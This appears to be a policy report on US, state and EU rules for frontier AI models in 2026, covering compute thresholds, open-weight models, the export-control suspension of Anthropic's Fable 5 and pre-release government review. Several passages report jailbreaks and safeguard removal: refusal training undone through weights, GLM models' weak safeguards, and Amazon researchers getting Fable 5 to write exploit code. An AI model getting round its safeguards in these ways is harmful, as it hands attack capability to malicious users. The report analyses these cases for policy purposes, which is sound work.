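A developer can get much of a large model's ability without repeating its training, by training a smaller model on the large model's answers. This is called distillation. Training a distilled model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of California's threshold and about a fifth of the EU's. If the larger model was good at writing malware and its answers covered that skill, the smaller model might be good at it too.

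New York's legislators foresaw this. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended definitions omit that clause. The clause would have been hard to enforce against a developer that denied copying, since an outsider cannot easily prove where training data came from. But without it, a distilled model is covered only if it uses as much compute as a model trained from scratch.

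Further training can also change a model a great deal. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built this model on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and improved it mainly through more reinforcement learning. The model gained 312 points on a ranking based on real work tasks and came third, 字母榜 reported. Moonshot also measured how well the model could write working attacks on software, and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Training the model to write better attacks instead might have used about the same amount of compute.

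Someone who has a model's weights can also change its safeguards, and can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. In the EU, a person who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, that threshold would be 4 × 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove refusals.

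California's wording leaves a similar gap. Compute from the original training run counts towards a modified model's total, so it still seems to qualify as a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A small group that strips the safeguards from another company's model therefore appears to have no duties, even though its version may be more dangerous than the original.

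A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of research findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the capabilities of frontier models within a year. California's legislators accepted this risk to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They wrote in SB 53 that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

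### Lines based on ability and revenue

A capability threshold more closely tracks the harm that officials want to prevent. It would cover a distilled model that can break into networks and exclude a huge model that cannot. But it depends on testing, which comes late and can underestimate a model's abilities. Under the June 2026 order, the classified benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The phrase "national-security risk" in the August framework could cover biology as well, but without a definition nobody outside government can be sure. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's public criteria, which a company can read before it decides what to build.

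The term "state-of-the-art" causes a different problem because it is relative. A new model with the abilities that Mythos Preview had in April 2026 would no longer be state-of-the-art by December, though it could do just as much damage to an unpatched network. A relative standard focuses attention on new abilities that defenders have not prepared for, and spares officials from testing every model that catches up. It makes sense for choosing which models to review early, but not for measuring danger.

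A month after the White House meeting, companies still did not know which models the government meant to cover. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) listed the definition of a covered model among several unanswered questions, and an industry source summed up the government's approach to new frontier models as "you know what I mean". The largest developers can manage with this because they talk to officials regularly, but smaller ones cannot easily ask for clarification. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended the meeting and that some smaller developers fear the leading companies are shaping the rules for everyone.

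Revenue is the easiest of the four criteria to check and a sensible guide to how many duties a company can afford, but it is the weakest indicator of danger. Legislators use it mainly to protect small companies from paperwork. An analysis of SB 53 by a committee of the California State Assembly describes how the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from its scope, to answer opponents' concerns. Because the bill uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a well-funded start-up could release one of the world's most capable models and still not count as large. A small laboratory owned by an online retailer would have to count all of the retailer's sales.

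### Why the federal framework leaves out open-weight models

The state laws treat open and closed models alike. SB 53 counts a model as deployed when its developer makes it available for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but not models with systemic risk, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The June order does not distinguish between open and closed models. An open-weight model could in principle cross the NSA's hacking threshold and still fall outside the framework the order created.

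The administration has not published its reasons for the exclusion. TechCentral.ie wrote that it was probably meant to keep the United States competitive with China, whose developers make many of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, however, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that officials seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering whether to add open models later.

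Supporters of the exclusion argue that the framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and that a Chinese developer has little reason to submit its model. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never meant to deal with models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Supporters also argue that if American developers of open models waited a month for officials while their Chinese rivals did not, some customers might switch to the Chinese models.

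Open-weight models also have benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

The case against the exclusion is that officials have more reason to examine an open model before release than a closed one, because a developer permanently loses control of a model once its weights are public.

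Safeguards on recent open models have been weak. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the safety group SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, its successor, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the earlier model.

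Critics also think the exclusion distorts the market, though they disagree about whom it helps. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Nolan reported that open developers instead fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

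Hoefer's argument explains why the framework cannot control Chinese models, but not why American developers of open models, such as Nvidia and Amazon, should be unable to use a voluntary process. Testers can examine open models before release, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot's decision to weaken its next model's hacking skills shows that a developer can still act on what it learns at that stage. The government could offer American developers of open models a voluntary review, which would take few resources and would not restrict models already in circulation.

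### How far behind open models are

How much it helps to limit access to a closed model depends partly on how soon people can download something similar. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay by taking each leading open model's score on an index of general ability and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best open-weight score, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

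The delay depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the delay grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka also cautions that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Trusted partners who receive a model before the public could therefore have more time than his figures suggest.

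Open models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's comparison, which covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that open developers might not quickly match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Epoch's higher figure is consistent with that warning, but the two groups used different tests, so the gap may not have widened. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

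A less capable model can still appeal to criminals because it is cheap. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

### What a national limit can achieve in that time

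The US government can delay the spread of a hacking ability but probably cannot stop it. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* went further and said it was already too late to contain the spread. It described a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments can no longer reserve these abilities for well-meaning users.

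That is right about permanent restriction, but even a few months of restriction can be valuable. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, the organisations with access found more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was also good at building complete attacks without human help, so the defenders' head start was about five months.

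Finding a weakness protects users only once they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how attackers might exploit the delay. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the underlying weaknesses and produced working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 each. If defenders use their head start to publish thousands of fixes and users are slow to install them, the fixes may help attackers.

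A 30-day government review before the first trusted partners get access also uses up about a third of a 93-day lead, or about a seventh of a lead of six to seven months. Officials can use the model to find weaknesses in government systems during that month, but hospitals and banks have to wait. Restricting public access may lengthen the lead, because outsiders need to query a model to distil it.

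A head start probably helps less against biological weapons than against hacking, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, while governments may need years to stockpile vaccines or improve hospitals. AISI's measurements cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities. Officials therefore cannot assume that they have six months to prepare for biological threats, or that six months would be enough.

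### Measures aimed at foreign models and chips

Since Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer for review, the government has looked for ways to restrict who uses their models. According to Axios, officials had already considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department had weighed using the Entity List, which restricts American dealings with named foreign organisations. Other officials considered an advisory discouraging people from using Chinese models.

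Members of Congress have proposed using the government's buying power to limit the use of Chinese AI models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs called this a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

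A ban of this kind could reduce the risk from hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and the risk that an important service comes to depend on one. Sending data to China is less of a worry when a company runs the model on its own computers. The ban would also do little against misuse, because criminals can download the models without a federal contract. Better American open models might draw customers away from Chinese ones, but criminals could download the American models too, which is another reason to test them before release.

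Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder to train the next model. The United States already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent time on chips in data centres elsewhere. On 19 November 2026 a new rule limited this access by requiring a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

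The effect could be large. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new Moonshot model were 64 days behind at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, going from six months between releases to a year would leave the company's best model about 14 months behind just before its successor arrived, instead of about eight. The gap for open models as a whole would grow by less, because other Chinese developers would release models in the meantime.

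Chip controls cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, which people can keep using and modifying with far less computing power than it took to train them. Distillation also lets a developer partly make up for a shortage of chips. American officials have complained more and more loudly that Chinese companies use it to copy American models, and Axios reported that the officials might respond with stronger measures.

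### What international declarations add

A country can limit only the developers and suppliers it can influence, so governments have also sought common commitments. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

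Even without a binding treaty, the alerts could help governments and companies prepare when a developer in another country discovers that criminals are using its model in a new way. The promise of testing adds less, because the signatories can decide for themselves when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call gives other governments no new power over the Chinese open-weight models that have come closest to the frontier. Two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

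## Finding the legal power: what a president can do without Congress

A US president can give orders to federal agencies, but needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to give orders to a private company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because he had neither. Congress has not passed a general law on the release of frontier models, so Trump's officials have relied on developers' cooperation, government contracts and older laws that Congress wrote for other technologies.

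### What Executive Order 14409 contains

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 takes up three pages of the Federal Register. After a statement of purpose, section 2 deals with defence. Trump gave the officials responsible for classified, military and civilian government networks 30 days to start protecting them better. CISA had to issue directives that civilian agencies must obey, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

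The same section set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA. When many organisations scan the same programs with AI, they may report one flaw several times, or more flaws than the programmers can repair. The clearinghouse's job is to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to repair first and distribute the fixes. Participation is voluntary for AI developers and infrastructure operators. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

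Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create the NSA's classified benchmark and the voluntary framework, through which developers offer models for early review and help choose trusted partners. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but gave no testing metrics or start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

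Only "advanced cyber capabilities" count towards the designation, not help with biological or chemical weapons.

The 30-day access period also starts earlier than many press reports suggest. S&P Global (2026), for example, described it as access up to 30 days before public release, but the order counts the 30 days back from the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners". If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, 60 days before the public. The gap could be much longer. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners' early access lasts, so a model might never reach the public.

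Section 3's final clause bars reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Section 4 gives priority to prosecuting AI-assisted hacking and lists existing federal laws against identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication). It creates no new crimes or heavier sentences, so its effect depends on how many investigators and prosecutors the Justice Department assigns. It may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but probably not a state-sponsored group in China like the one that used Anthropic's agents in 2025.

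### Why developers can decline

The order binds agencies but is voluntary for companies. Trump signed it under the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws" and cited no statute that would let him make a developer submit a model. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed a licence without such a statute, either existing or newly passed by Congress, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. If that is right, Trump could not have required licences under the authority he cited, even if the order had no clause ruling them out.

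The clause is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. An agency that could already stop a company from distributing a model therefore kept that power, and ten days later the Commerce Department claimed to have it.

Because review is voluntary, a major developer may decline to take part, a gap the Congressional Research Service also identified. Just Security expects the largest companies to join anyway, because they help design the rules and may gain an advantage over smaller competitors. The largest companies have since gone further than the order asks. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre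 expansion* (2026).

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's tests also depend on developers' consent. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they allow government testers to examine models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place on classified systems. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

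The agreements cover more kinds of danger than the June order. NIST lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the centre's subjects, alongside cybersecurity. But the agreements give the testers access to models without the power to block a release. If CAISI found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer could still release the model.

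The arrangement also depends on developers trusting CAISI. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relayed reports that, days after the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Any such ban was incomplete or short-lived, because CAISI later published results for the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A company in a political dispute with the White House may therefore hesitate to give CAISI an unprotected model.

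### Memorandum 11 and the government as a customer

The government can set conditions for its own suppliers without a new statute. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, governs how the military, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies buy and use AI. It applies to developers only through their contracts.

Memorandum 11 requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer would have to ask before adding a new filter to such a model. Where the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for example to keep a product that a mission needs,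 but must report each one to the White House.

Agencies must also speed up buying from several suppliers, which gives any one developer less power to refuse. A separate part covers cooperation with willing companies against theft of their technology, including distillation by foreign competitors.

Losing federal contracts would cost a company money but would not stop it from releasing a model to the public. The threat of losing them would not affect a developer such as Z.ai, which has none.

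### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, can take the harsher step of designating a supplier a supply-chain risk. It can then exclude the company from sensitive contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in that work. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

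Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The company challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

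The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any developer that hosts or updates its own model has a similar ability, so the reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors too. The reasoning gives the government considerable freedom in choosing suppliers, but no power over what those suppliers sell to everyone else.

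### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other orders, even if the companies do not want to work with the government. The act also lets officials demand information about industries that matter to national defence, and Biden relied on it for the reporting requirements in his 2023 executive order.

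A president could use the act to get information or computing services, but it is poorly suited to keeping a model off the market. The act allows a president to control distribution in the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might qualify, but a finished model would be harder to describe as scarce because copying it costs little. Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. Trump did not cite the act in the June order.

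### How the government took Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the controls carry criminal penalties. The bureau normally publishes a list of controlled items, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that it immediately needs a licence. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

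On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending their systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they reported that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit one.

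David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a similar account. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which could take a few weeks.

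At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

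The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Organisations using Mythos 5 for defence also lost access, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5. A week earlier, Trump had told agencies to make sure no company could switch off an AI system the military depended on.

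On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

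In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also said it would give officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and join the clearinghouse. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stopped more harmless programming requests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented a customer that sued over the suspension, notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

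### Whether using a model counts as an export

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is the 2018 act's provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Either ground can support the letter only if the export rules cover the model and a customer who asks it a question is receiving an export.

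The rules cover "technology", meaning information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Commerce had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as this kind of technology, and the letter did not identify any other item that someone needed Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. The weights fit the definition better, because whoever has them can run the model. But in May 2025 Commerce had announced that it was rescinding a Biden-era rule that put some models' weights on the control list.

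The second condition is harder to meet. A customer sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, while the weights stay where they are. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The House of Representatives seems to have shared this understanding, since in January 2026 it passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

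Commerce could reply that access to Fable 5 is as good as possession, because a foreign developer can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do that, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why they should treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

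The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify as technology, because someone could need them to use controlled hacking tools, and the customer plainly receives those instructions. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the government would also need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Lutnick's restriction also covered the models as a whole rather than a category of answer.

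The order's breadth is another difficulty. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, but his letter applied worldwide and covered civilians as well as military officers. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for the concern about foreign military intelligence but no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

Sanctions law might not have solved the problem. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress barred the president from using that act to control "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, this route is even weaker than export controls.

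Export law therefore gives the government a good case for controlling a foreign employee's access to the weights, but a weak one for controlling an ordinary customer's use of a chatbot. Restricting only foreign employees' access would have left Fable 5 on sale and might have shut out some of the people needed to repair its safeguards. The rules also exempt widely distributed software, so even the stronger case might fail for an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

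No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

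### Whether the danger justified the order

The government had reasons to act quickly. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from the same abilities. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. If he was right, every day of delay gave attackers more time to copy the method. He thought Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety, and he saw the export order as a last resort.

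Anthropic replied that the method unlocked only routine defensive work. It tested eight other models, including an older, much less capable one of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no uplift. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also warned that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release a new model.

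Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests, but it also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This doesn't rule out a serious flaw in one place, but it makes the worldwide suspension look disproportionate, especially as nobody has published evidence that the method gave access to the model's most dangerous capabilities.

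Commerce's process makes the decision harder to defend. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and did not have to. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI is the part of Commerce that does such work. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand.

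In June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They requested the technical tests behind the order and asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic led some people to suspect a political motive for the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. This does not show that officials invented the danger, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce could adopt one by creating a temporary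 export category with technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts, but it objected to how Commerce had acted. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that other developers and their customers were worried too. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Developers may therefore treat voluntary review as compulsory, even though the order forbids a licensing requirement.

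Even an order with firm legal backing may come too late. Forrest (2026) points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* that action after release will not always work, particularly once other people have the weights. Such orders work best against developers that keep their models closed and monitor their users, and those developers already have some of the strongest safeguards.

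### Powers over biological risks

Federal policy on AI and biology relies more on making the materials for a weapon harder to get than on limiting access to models. Laboratories can order synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A supplier can compare each request with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA. These checks work the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

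Biden's administration published a screening framework in 2024 under which laboratories that received federal research money were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that checked orders and customers. In May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a new version, leaving laboratories and suppliers unsure which rules would apply.

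The White House had set out more ambitious plans in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan recommended requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' word. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, because someone might split an order among several companies so that none recognises the whole sequence. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for biological risks. The plan is a policy statement with no legal force, so each measure needs a further rule, contract or agreement.

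A funding condition can cover most university laboratories, but not a private buyer who takes no federal money. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but a malicious customer can look for a supplier that does not. Trump's May 2025 order called for a separate strategy for research without federal funding, and for a proposal to Congress wherever agencies lacked the authority to carry out that strategy.

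## Reviewing a model before release and choosing its first users

By the time a government orders a company to withdraw a model, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, thousands of customers may depend on it and attackers may already have used it. The Trump administration has therefore also tried to examine new models before launch and to influence who gets them first. The June 2026 order outlines a voluntary process for doing so. Officials finished the details at the start of August, in a framework they have shown to some companies but not published.

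### The steps of a review

Under the order, the process can start while the developer is still building the model. The developer asks whether the model is likely to count as a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director decides, using the classified benchmark. If the answer is yes, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get the model. The developer and the agencies choose those partners together. The developer later opens the model to more customers. The order sets no date for this and doesn't require anyone's permission.

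The order left the working rules to the framework. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), these were to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, permitted uses, nondisclosure and insider risk (the danger that someone with authorised access steals or leaks the model). These terms matter to developers because a thief who copied the weights from a government computer could sell them to a competitor or publish them, and the developer could not undo the loss.

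Outsiders know the contents of the framework only from people who have seen it, who told Axios that agencies would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and no single office would run it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A late version is closer to what customers will get, but if reviewers find a serious problem in it, the developer has little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

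Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft of the arrangement before the White House presented the final version at a meeting on 4 August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. Officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, and a month later the companies were relying largely on memory, Axios reported. They were still unsure how to approach the government about a new model and who would examine it.

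The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. When reporters asked why the White House would not publish the framework, an official replied that just because something was unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

The choice of trusted partners is the least settled step. Nobody has published a list of partners or any criteria for choosing them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether a foreign government could qualify. This matters most for Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested several American models before release. If the framework excluded the institute until launch, developers would lose one of their most experienced testers.

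A review before release can help a developer improve a model's safeguards. In 2025, under the agreements described earlier, CAISI and the British institute tested several versions, including early ones, of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the testers' findings helped the company improve its defences. A single review in the last month before launch would give a developer fewer chances to make changes and have them retested.

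### The limited release of GPT-5.6

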